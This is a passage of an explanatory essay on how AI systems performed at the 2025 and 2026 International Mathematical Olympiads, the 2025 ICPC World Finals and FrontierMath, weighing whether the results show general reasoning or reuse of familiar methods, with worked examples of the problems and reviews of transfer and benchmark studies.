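To compare difficulty across years, Burnham used the MOHS ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The ratings run from 0 to 50 in steps of 5. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) describes 25 as the lowest rating at which members of the strongest teams could conceivably have difficulty.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS | Burnham's assessment | The two gold-medal models |
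|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long and laborious | Solved it laboriously |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Solved it by the usual route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Solved it by the usual route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved it by the usual route |
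| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard, creative and abstract | Did not find the answer |

The 2025 IMO had five problems rated 25 or lower and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had at least five problems rated that low, and only two other problems were rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, it could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, let alone passed it.

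Problem 1 was the easiest for people but gave the models some trouble. It gives a triangular array of points, with n points along each side, and asks for n different lines that together pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The question is how many of the n lines can be sunny. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a former contestant draws a first intuition from the fact that the number of points grows roughly with the square of n, while the number of lines grows only with n.

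When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. There are 3(n − 1) points on the boundary. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points, which is less than 3(n − 1) when n is at least 4. Deleting the line that runs along a side, together with the points on it, leaves the same triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and just as many sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, where trying the possibilities gives 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

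A person can see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, and Chen's reference solution deals with the reduction in a sentence. Google's model wrote paragraphs of algebra to prove the same thing, and OpenAI's proof had a similar structure. If the points are pairs (a, b) of positive whole numbers with a + b ≤ n + 1, one can remove the side a = 1, write a' = a − 1, and check that the remaining pairs satisfy a' + b ≤ n. Each side needs such a check. Burnham attributes this use of algebra to a lack of spatial intuition, a weakness he had noticed in other language models, and guesses that the new models just needed more thinking time to find the algebraic substitute. The proofs show that models can reach a correct answer by a route that people would not choose, and that a problem's difficulty for people may not predict its difficulty for a model. None of the public models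 that MathArena tested solved this problem, which was rated 5, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which was rated 25.

Problem 3 looks harder. A function f maps positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, and for every a and b, f(a) must divide b^a − f(b)^f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. A solver can make rapid progress by substituting simple values. Setting both a and b equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) divides f(n)^f(n), it must also divide n^n. Substituting primes then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

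In the second case, if some odd prime r divided f(n), the condition with a = n and b = r would require f(n), and so r, to divide r^n − 1. This is impossible because r divides r^n. So 2 is the only possible prime factor of f(n). If n is odd, f(n) must be 1, because it divides the odd number n^n. If n is even, setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides n. Therefore f(n) is at most 4n. For n = 4, for example, 3⁴ − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5, so f(4) is at most 16. Constructing a function that reaches this limit completes the proof that c = 4.

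Each step follows from the common practice in number theory of substituting small numbers and primes to see what the condition gives. Both gold-medal models followed this path with minor variations. The problem's wording was new and its function unfamiliar, but the method was standard. This strongly supports the sceptical reading of problem 3, although the proof still required about five correct steps in the right order.

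### Why problem 6 was different

Problem 6 is about covering part of a 2025-by-2025 grid with non-overlapping rectangular tiles so that exactly one small square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The task is to find the smallest possible number of tiles. The answer is 2,112. A natural guess is 4,048, the number required when the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal.

Here the obvious approach leads to the wrong number. A solver has to find a much better arrangement of uncovered squares and then prove that no other arrangement needs fewer tiles. In *Notes on IMO 2025*, the blogger zhangshaojia07 (2026) explains one key idea, which is to treat the uncovered squares as an ordering of the numbers from 1 to 2025. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any such ordering contains a rising sequence and a falling sequence (whose members need not be next to one another) with lengths that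 multiply to at least 2025. Since 2025 is 45², these lengths add up to at least 90. This sum helps explain the answer, which is 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112.

Only 6 of the 630 contestants solved the problem completely. No language model received the point that MathArena's marking scheme gave for a suitable arrangement, so Burnham concluded that none had even found the right number. In his terms, the problem requires abstraction, creativity and depth all at once. But the Erdős–Szekeres theorem is familiar to olympiad contestants, so the models may not have needed a new method. The difficulty is seeing that a theorem about orderings applies to tiles, and finding the rest of the argument. The failure is therefore evidence that models in 2025 were limited in how well they could combine known methods, but it does not show what they would do with a problem that no known method could solve.

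An OpenAI researcher did report one improvement on problem 6: the company's model indicated that it had not found the answer. Davis and Marcus had considered recognizing failure the really important challenge in the spring, when every model they discussed had claimed success.

### How much the gold medals showed

Burnham judged that the five solved problems showed only incremental progress. Models had already come close on comparable problems, and he thought the new systems had mainly turned that potential into complete proofs. A result from Yichen Huang and Lin Yang supports this. They got the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems through repeated checking and revision. Marcus and Davis add that two of the solutions needed problem-specific hints, so the result is less clear-cut than the companies' results. Still, a public model with a better harness could evidently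 do much of what a gold medal required.

The models' reliability impressed Burnham. Each company's model submitted a single proof per problem, and none of the five contained a logical gap. A computer can easily check a number but not an argument in ordinary English, so the models could meet a standard that only expert readers could judge. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Math competitions*, places contest problems on a common difficulty scale. The 2025 IMO had three problems at level 7, two at level 8 and one at level 9. GPT-5 succeeded in more than 67% of its attempts at levels 6 and 7 and solved every problem there at least once in four tries, so the remaining difficulty at those levels was solving them consistently.

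Reliability also matters to the template argument. One wrong step can spoil a proof, so a model's score could rise sharply because it makes fewer mistakes in applying the same methods, even if it doesn't understand a wider range of problems.

Burnham's verdict should be treated with some caution for two reasons. First, the ratings are opinions. Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, regretted that they had led students into endless quarrels about difficulty, and advised more advanced students to stop using them and ask instead what makes a particular problem hard. An error of 5 or 10 points would not close the gap between problems 3 and 6, but it could alter the comparison between problem 3 and the USAMO problem that Deep Think had already solved. Second, and more seriously, problem 1 suggests that a scale built on human experience can rank problems differently from how hard they are for a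 language model, so "somewhere between 25 and 50" is not really a measurement of what AI could do.

### General methods and general ability

OpenAI made a stronger claim about its training than Google did. In announcing the result, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the company had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Simon Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). If the same techniques work for any subject, olympiad success might be an early sign of broader improvement. The commentary *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* called this claimed generality the most impressive part of the result.

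Davis and Marcus called the scores awfully impressive but pointed out that neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would carry over to other kinds of problem. They wanted to know whether the systems could handle other mathematics and science, whether the training had made them worse at anything, and how much each problem had cost to solve.

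Davis and Marcus also found clues in the proofs. Google's solution to the geometry problem used the kind of classical argument that its setters presumably had in mind. OpenAI's turned the figure into algebraic equations and manipulated them for more than 300 lines. OpenAI's proofs were also unusually terse, full of sentence fragments and brief reassurances, unlike the smooth prose of other language models. Davis and Marcus took this as a strong sign that the system was not a standard language model, and so doubted that it could be applied as widely as one. Burnham noticed the same style but suspected that it was not significant, since the logic was sound and the text might just be closer to the model's raw working. Style is weak evidence here, because training on long solutions could change how a model writes without limiting what it can write about.

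The companies' disclosures support a weaker claim than the word "general" suggests. A training technique can be general, in that it would work for law or chemistry as well as mathematics, yet produce a model that is good only at the subjects to which it was applied. Google describes preparing its model specifically for mathematics, with theorem-proving data and IMO hints. OpenAI's claim is about its technique. Finding out whether the ability itself is general would require testing the same model on other subjects before and after the training that made it good at proofs.

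Davis and Marcus were much too pessimistic about research. They called it pure fantasy that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, and noted that a machine had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, in 1996. By August 2026 AI had solved the unit distance conjecture and other famous problems. This does not refute their point about the olympiad, that in July 2025 five school-level proofs and an undisclosed method could not settle the matter.

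### How juries keep out familiar problems

The IMO's organisers work to avoid reusing old problems. Frequent reuse could let a model succeed with a single template. Countries propose problems, a committee draws up a shortlist and a jury of team leaders chooses the paper. Po-Shen Loh, a former coach of the US team, has described how juries reject problems that resemble earlier ones. Team leaders have a strong reason to look for resemblances, because a student who had practised a similar problem would have an unfair advantage.

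This screening is imperfect. Chen notes that the jury has only a few days to work through a shortlist of more than 30 problems, which he considers far too little time. Its members also cannot know everything a language model was trained on. Burnham cites problem 3 on the 2025 USAMO, which is related to a topic called Gabriel graphs. The organisers probably expected no contestant to notice the link, but the models recognised it in their attempts. That knowledge was not enough to solve the problem, but on another problem an obscure article might give a model the idea that students would have to invent.

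A jury compares whole problems, but the argument that models fill in templates is about methods. The jury could reasonably accept the function in problem 3 of 2025 as new, even though the solution consists of substituting primes into a divisibility condition, which contestants have practised many times. If juries do their work well, high marks count against the claim that models only fill in one template taken from a near-identical problem, but models may still need only a good supply of familiar methods.

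*EEFSUVA* (2025) is a benchmark of problems from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It describes these problems as about as hard as those of the IMO but much less common on the web, and reports that leading models did notably worse on them than on other olympiad benchmarks. This result would be expected if success depended on having seen many similar problems.

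The comparison controls for difficulty only as well as the compilers judged it, and problems that are hard for humans may not be equally hard for models. The contests circulate less, but they are also known for requiring nonstandard techniques, so a model might do worse because it had read fewer such problems or because the problems demanded more originality. To separate these explanations, one could take problems of the same type and rated difficulty from well-known and obscure contests, and have experts who do not know the source classify the methods. The lower scores are still a reason not to generalise from the IMO to all olympiad mathematics, though the compilers called their results preliminary.

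### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. Seven of its 666 contestants scored a perfect 42, as did several AI systems. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), had solved all six problems. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week.

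Xiaohongshu described its result as the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official marking. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a news agency report, technology companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a fixed time. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human help and the organisers marked its proofs. In an informal, unofficial test, the investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each.

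The chip company NVIDIA entered a system that officially scored 30, one point above the mark needed for gold. It got full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 but only one point on each of problems 3 and 6. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how it worked in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model first wrote 384 attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise, it revised the most promising attempts and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

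Its own judges had estimated about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models that assessed the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model judges share a blind spot, which suggests that adding more would not fix this. That is a reason for some caution about unofficial perfect scores marked only by models, especially since the errors occurred on the two hardest problems.

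*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful unofficial test of five models on the six problems, all released after the models' training cutoffs. The grading was strict, giving seven points for a complete proof and none for a proof with an unproved essential step. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proof audited it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's own coding software and in AutoFyn, a harness that manages long tasks. AutoFyn raised the average score of a weaker model, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 to 32.0 points. More attempts and better organisation helped models below Fable 5's level finish problems within their reach, but none of these models' 18 runs solved problem 3 in either harness.

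### Whether 2026 answers Burnham's objection

The official human scores show that problems 3 and 6 on the 2026 paper were demanding. A team of six can earn up to 42 points on each problem. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists 27 points on problem 3 and 30 on problem 6 for the United States, which finished second. Australia, in 28th place, earned 4 and 7, and New Zealand, in 57th, earned 1 on each. The mark needed for gold was also lower than in 2025, at 29 instead of 35. Most contestants could not solve these two problems, but several members of the strongest teams could. Burnham had wanted problems of roughly this difficulty in 2025.

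Problem 3 is also a better test of whether obvious steps are enough. Two players divide a stick of length 1. Liu Bang marks up to n points on it, then Xiang Yu marks up to n more, and they cut the stick at all the marks. They then take turns choosing a piece, starting with Liu. The task is to find how much of the stick Liu can guarantee himself. With n = 1, Liu should mark a point one third of the way along. If Xiang then halves the longer part, all three pieces are equal and Liu gets two of them. Evan Chen (2026) shows in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* that, in general, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, doubling each time, which guarantees him 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick. For n = 1, 2 and 3 this is 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15.

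Someone could guess this formula from small cases and get full credit under final-answer scoring. It is much harder to prove that Xiang can always hold Liu to that share. A natural strategy is for Xiang to look repeatedly at the two longest pieces and either halve one or cut it to match the other. Chen gives a stick with n = 5 for which every strategy of this form fails, whereas the obvious approach was sufficient for the previous year's problem 3.

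In the solution Chen presents, Xiang compares groups of segments instead of individual ones. Liu's n marks create n + 1 segments, which can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length lies between 0 and 1, so by the pigeonhole principle two groups have totals that differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). After removing any segments they share, Xiang lays the two groups side by side and cuts each to match the cuts in the other, so that nearly all their pieces form equal pairs. Xiang halves the remaining segments. The players then split each equal pair, and Liu's lead is no greater than the difference between the groups. Chen also shows, with several versions of the argument, that Xiang cannot reduce the lead any further when Liu uses the doubling ratio.

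The pigeonhole principle is one of the first techniques that olympiad contestants learn. The solution is difficult because contestants must think to apply the principle to the total lengths of groups, and then invent a cutting strategy that can use the result. Problem 6, which also requires more than routine work, concerns a sequence in which each new number is the smallest that shares a factor with all the earlier ones. It asks for a proof that the gaps eventually repeat. A sequence that starts at 15 continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36 and so on. It contains exactly the numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so the pattern repeats every 30. The general proof has to show that very large prime factors never affect which numbers belong. Chen reports that some of the coordinators tried to prove a purely combinatorial version, which ignores the order of the whole numbers, and that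 this version is false.

The perfect scores therefore answer the part of Burnham's objection about difficulty. In 2026, models solved hard problems of a kind missing from the 2025 paper, including a combinatorial one on which a plausible standard strategy fails. The scores are also strong evidence against the single-template claim for these problems, unless someone finds a closely related earlier problem that the jury missed. But a model could have combined the pigeonhole principle with a new cutting strategy without finding any method that is new to the literature, so the recombination claim survives if it allows that models can make difficult and unexpected connections.

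Answering Burnham's question about how the models reached their solutions requires comparing their proofs. A model could have found the idea of comparing groups or, as AlphaProof did in 2024, reached a valid argument through a long analysis that reveals little structure. The companion study to *AutoFyn Technical Report* archives every graded proof with a record of how the model arrived at it. From these records, mathematicians could check whether Fable 5's solution to the stick problem contains the pairing idea, whether the model tried the failed strategy first, and what made it change its approach.

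## Programming contests and transfer to other subjects

Even original Olympiad proofs come from a single subject. Within two months of the 2025 IMO, OpenAI and Google also entered closely related systems in the world's leading university programming contest, which gave an early indication of whether their ability extended beyond mathematics.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students write programs to solve problems. The judges run each program on secret test data and accept it only if every output is correct and arrives within a time limit. A team can resubmit after a rejection, with a time penalty. At the World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 teams had five hours for 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won with 11, according to the results archive CPHOF, and the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong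 University solved 10 each.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model selected which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the judges accepted the system's first submission for each. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI said in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that the system competed in the official onsite AI track with the same time limit and judge as the students.

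GPT-5's part in this is good evidence on fresh problems, because OpenAI had released the model four weeks before the contest. However, the conditions were easier than at the IMO because OpenAI's models could compile and test their programs, though without internet access. Willison notes that both companies' IMO results used no tools. A model that can run its program may find a mistake that it would have missed in a written proof. A contestant also learns from eight rejections, and an olympiad contestant gets no such feedback. OpenAI said that it had built no special harness for the contest, but two models, one of which picks the answers, are already a simple harness.

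Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and improved their programs using all the attempts so far. The system solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, which would have put it second among the university teams. The organisers confirmed that its solutions were correct but did not examine the system, much as at the IMO.

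It is less clear whether the same models had won the olympiad medals. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that they had, and that they also reached gold level at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. But OpenAI had described its IMO entrant as an experimental model separate from GPT-5, so the overlap probably involves only the experimental model in the ICPC system. GPT-5, which solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, did not win the IMO medal. Lin and Cheng say only that Google's result "builds directly on" its IMO medal, and they describe further reinforcement learning on some of the hardest programming problems. Neither company has therefore shown a single unchanged model succeeding at both mathematics and programming.

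### How Gemini solved Problem C

No university team solved Problem C, but both AI systems did. The problem describes a network of ducts that carry liquid to a set of reservoirs, and the task is to fill every reservoir as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and a program cannot try them all.

Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value for how much filling it counts. Dynamic programming, a standard technique that builds the answer to a large problem from answers to smaller ones, finds the best setting of the ducts for any fixed set of priorities. The minimax theorem implies that the program should then look for the priorities that make this best result as poor as possible.

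A small case shows why this works. Suppose a pump supplies two reservoirs, and B is half the size of A. If a share x of the water goes to A, then A fills at rate x and B at rate 2(1 − x). The slower rate determines the finishing time, so the best choice makes the rates equal, which happens at x = 2/3, where both are 2/3. Now suppose A has priority p and B has priority 1 − p, and we maximise the weighted total px + 2(1 − p)(1 − x). The maximum always comes from sending all the water to one reservoir, so it is the larger of p and 2(1 − p). This maximum is smallest at p = 2/3, where it equals 2/3, the same answer as before. In a large network, the second calculation replaces a search over every duct with a search over priorities. Gemini carried out that search by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that could not contain the minimum.

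The minimax theorem, dynamic programming and this kind of search are all textbook material, so Gemini's solution looks like a combination of known methods rather than a single template or a new method. The students' failure to solve the problem does not prove that the idea was exceptionally deep, since teams under time pressure must choose which problems to attempt. The winning team solved every problem except C, including the two that Gemini missed, so the order of difficulty again differed between people and machines.

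### What a second subject adds

After the IMO, Davis and Marcus suspected that OpenAI's system was too unusual to be widely useful. If the experimental model also did well in programming, it was at least not a narrow theorem-proving engine like AlphaProof. Unlike math olympiads, programming contests also require a procedure that works quickly on every permitted input.

The result adds much less support to the claim that the models have general reasoning. Contest programming overlaps with contest mathematics because it draws heavily on combinatorics, number theory and graph theory. Both subjects also have large public archives of solved problems, and software can check the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning in each. OpenAI said that it trained no model specifically for the ICPC, but its models may still have been trained on programming problems.

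Suppose, for illustration, that a model with one general ability has a 90% chance of doing well in a second subject. A model that learns each subject separately might have an 80% chance if its developer trained it on the second subject, and a 10% chance otherwise. Success in the second subject is then 9 times as likely with a general ability as with separate learning if the model had no training in that subject, but only 1.1 times as likely if it did. How the second subject figured in training therefore matters more than the number of subjects. A third or fourth subject with its own archive and automatic marking would add little evidence.

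### Knowledge, logic and observation

Contest problems vary in how much they depend on known methods, so scores by type of problem can help show what a model is good at. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro* for this purpose, collecting 584 problems from the ICPC, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the contest website Codeforces as the contests took place. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it requires.

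Knowledge-heavy problems need an established algorithm or data structure, which the contestant mostly has to recognise and write correctly. Logic-heavy problems require a step-by-step derivation, as in combinatorics or dynamic programming. Observation-heavy problems become easy once the solver notices something unexpected. For example, two players start with a chocolate bar of 5 by 7 squares and take turns breaking one piece along a line, and whoever makes the last break wins. Each break adds one piece, so getting from one piece to 35 always takes 34 breaks, and the second player wins however they play.

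The models of mid-2025 did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems and worst on observation-heavy ones, such as those involving game theory or greedy algorithms, which take the best-looking option at each step. The template argument predicts this pattern. The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people, and found that the model made more mistakes in the underlying idea and fewer in writing the code. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came largely from precise implementation and the use of tools rather than superior reasoning.

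Their best-known result is that the best model, o4-mini-high, with one attempt and no tools, solved 83% of easy problems, 53% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, which have Codeforces ratings above 3,000. On the Codeforces scale, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)). The model's rating was 2,116, so its chance on a problem rated 3,000 was about 0.6%. A human contestant with the same rating would also solve almost none of the hard problems. The differences between problem types are better evidence than the zero about how the models work.

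Even those differences have more than one explanation. When Zheng and colleagues allowed ten attempts per problem, the rating of o4-mini-medium rose from about 1,800 to about 2,300, and several observation-heavy categories were among those that improved most. They suggest that a contestant can often solve such problems by guessing a rule, and that more attempts allow more guesses. A correct guess would pass the judges' tests, but an olympiad grader would require a proof.

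Models have improved greatly since then. Google reported a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. By the same formula, a model with the second rating has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000. Overall ratings don't isolate performance on observation-heavy problems, which could still be the weak point because a model can raise its rating by improving on any of the three types. The ICPC entries had tools and several attempts, so their success does not directly refute the finding about single attempts without tools.

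### A common factor across benchmarks

Another way to look for a general ability is to compare many models on many tests. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single hidden variable may explain most of the variation. Psychologists use factor analysis to find such variables. In its simplest form, a model's score on test j is λⱼf plus an error, where f is the model's level on the hidden variable and λⱼ measures how strongly the score depends on it. If the scores are standardised and the errors are independent, two tests with λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

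Researchers have found broad factors of this kind in language models, but the factors may not be abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Similarly, height and reading ability correlate across a primary school because older children are taller and read better, but growing taller does not improve anyone's reading.

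Kearns built a statistical model in which model size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. Treating size separately removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a rival method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to model size. Some capabilities still covered several tests, so the result does not imply that every test measures something different. But it undermines the inference that a single reasoning ability is rising because all the scores rise together.

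The data came from open models, and the relations between scores might differ for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Developers who make a larger model usually also improve its training data in several subjects, so correlations between scores cannot show what would happen if they improved only its mathematics.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning with their base models. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks (such as science questions, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation).

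The study measures transfer with a ratio. For each group of tests, it averages the relative change in score from the base model to the tuned one. It then divides the average for a non-mathematics group by the average for mathematics and multiplies by 100. In a hypothetical case, if tuning raises mathematics from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and programming from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the transfer index for programming is 20. If instruction-following falls from 80 to 72, its index is −20. Tests with low starting scores can dominate the average, because an increase from 5 to 10 counts as 100% and one from 50 to 55 as only 10%. The index also becomes unstable if the gain in mathematics is small.

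Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not improve in other areas, and some got worse. But the models differed in size, training data and starting point, so this comparison could not identify the cause. Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained versions of it on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

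Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance on other reasoning tasks and largely preserved its general abilities, while imitation often made it worse at other tasks. To find out why, the team compared the models' internal activity and the probabilities they assigned to each next word. Imitation had changed both considerably, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics, and reinforcement learning had changed them much less. A plausible explanation is that a model copying someone else's solutions must adopt their wording along with their reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own habits more frequent.

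This is better evidence for general reasoning than a second contest medal, because the researchers controlled what the additional training contained. It shows that practice in mathematics can improve performance in other subjects, but that a large gain in mathematics does not always carry over. Two models with the same mathematics score can perform differently in other subjects because of how they reached that score, so the score alone is not enough to predict transfer.

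The experiment leaves some doubt about what transferred. Qwen3-14B had already been trained on a great deal of science and programming text, so reinforcement learning may have taught it to use that material more carefully, for example by checking its steps. That habit would be useful across subjects, but it is different from an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. The comparison with imitation is also complicated by the fact that the imitated solutions came from another model. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions would help separate the effect of imitation from the effect of unfamiliar text. Finally, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on one subject may behave differently from a leading system trained on dozens.

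### Mathematics and software in late 2026

The leading models of 2026 do well in both mathematics and programming, but they rank differently in each. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch also calculates versions for particular subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

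The three-point difference is small. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of about three points either way for recent leading models' overall scores, and a subject index based on fewer tests may be less certain. The best overall score has been rising by 14 points a year, so three points is about 11 weeks of progress. However, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also put Fable 5.1 ahead in a separate coding index, by 70 to 67.

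A newer paper, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), suggests a similar unevenness across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak in software engineering. If a single ability determined performance in every field, the model with the most of it should lead in all of them, apart from chance and differences in specialised knowledge. The results suggest that subject-specific training still matters among the best models. They are also compatible with a large component of ability shared across fields, because every model tested is far better in both subjects than the models of 2024.

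Software engineering also differs from contest programming. An ICPC problem specifies exactly what the program must do, and a correct solution may be only a page long. An engineer may have to work out what a customer wants, find the relevant part of a large program and change it without breaking something else. Tests can check some of this work but seldom all of it.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

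AI has tended to advance fastest in subjects where software can check the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgement. As evidence they cite their own project, CRUX, which asked leading AI agents to conduct open-ended research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

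METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar contrast in November 2026. The length of the checkable tasks that models could complete was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

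Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. Their successors reached the top of Epoch's capabilities index in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

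These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. To measure growth, researchers would have to track both kinds of task over time on comparable scales. A verdict of "rejected" or "below the employee standard" can stay the same while the work improves. In an earlier Epoch experiment, AI failed all of a researcher's tasks, so 65% on the later set may well reflect progress, although the tasks and marking were different.

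The gap is still what one would expect if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks transferred only partially to other work. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, credits that training for the gains in mathematics and coding and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined. But many open-ended tasks are also long, require models to gather information from several places and depend on a particular organisation's preferences, and a model that reasons well could fail for any of those reasons. Researchers could separate these causes by varying one feature at a time. For example, they could compare short open-ended tasks in mathematics, such as judging which of two conjectures is more worth pursuing, with checkable tasks of the same length in a subject on which the model has had little training. Poor results on the first would point to difficulty with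 judgement, and poor results on the second to limited transfer between subjects.

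## FrontierMath and other unpublished expert questions

Contest problems use methods that thousands of students practise. Epoch AI created the FrontierMath benchmark to test models on mathematics that mostly only specialists know, and it keeps the newly written questions off the web. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on the benchmark's hardest part rose from about 5% to 98%. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for that rise. A better one is that the models memorised methods, because a leading model is trained on far more mathematics than any of the question writers has read.

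### How Epoch AI built the benchmark

By 2024 the older mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the leading models. That November, Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians released a harder test, FrontierMath, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The best models at the time solved less than 2% of it. Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them extremely difficult. He thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest ones for several years.

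The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, but allows more advanced tools. Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions of early doctoral research. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

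FrontierMath scores only the final answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python programs before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so blind guessing won't work, but a model can still reach the right answer through a step it has not proved. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems across all runs. 量子位 reports that these solutions relied on assumptions that were true but not properly justified.

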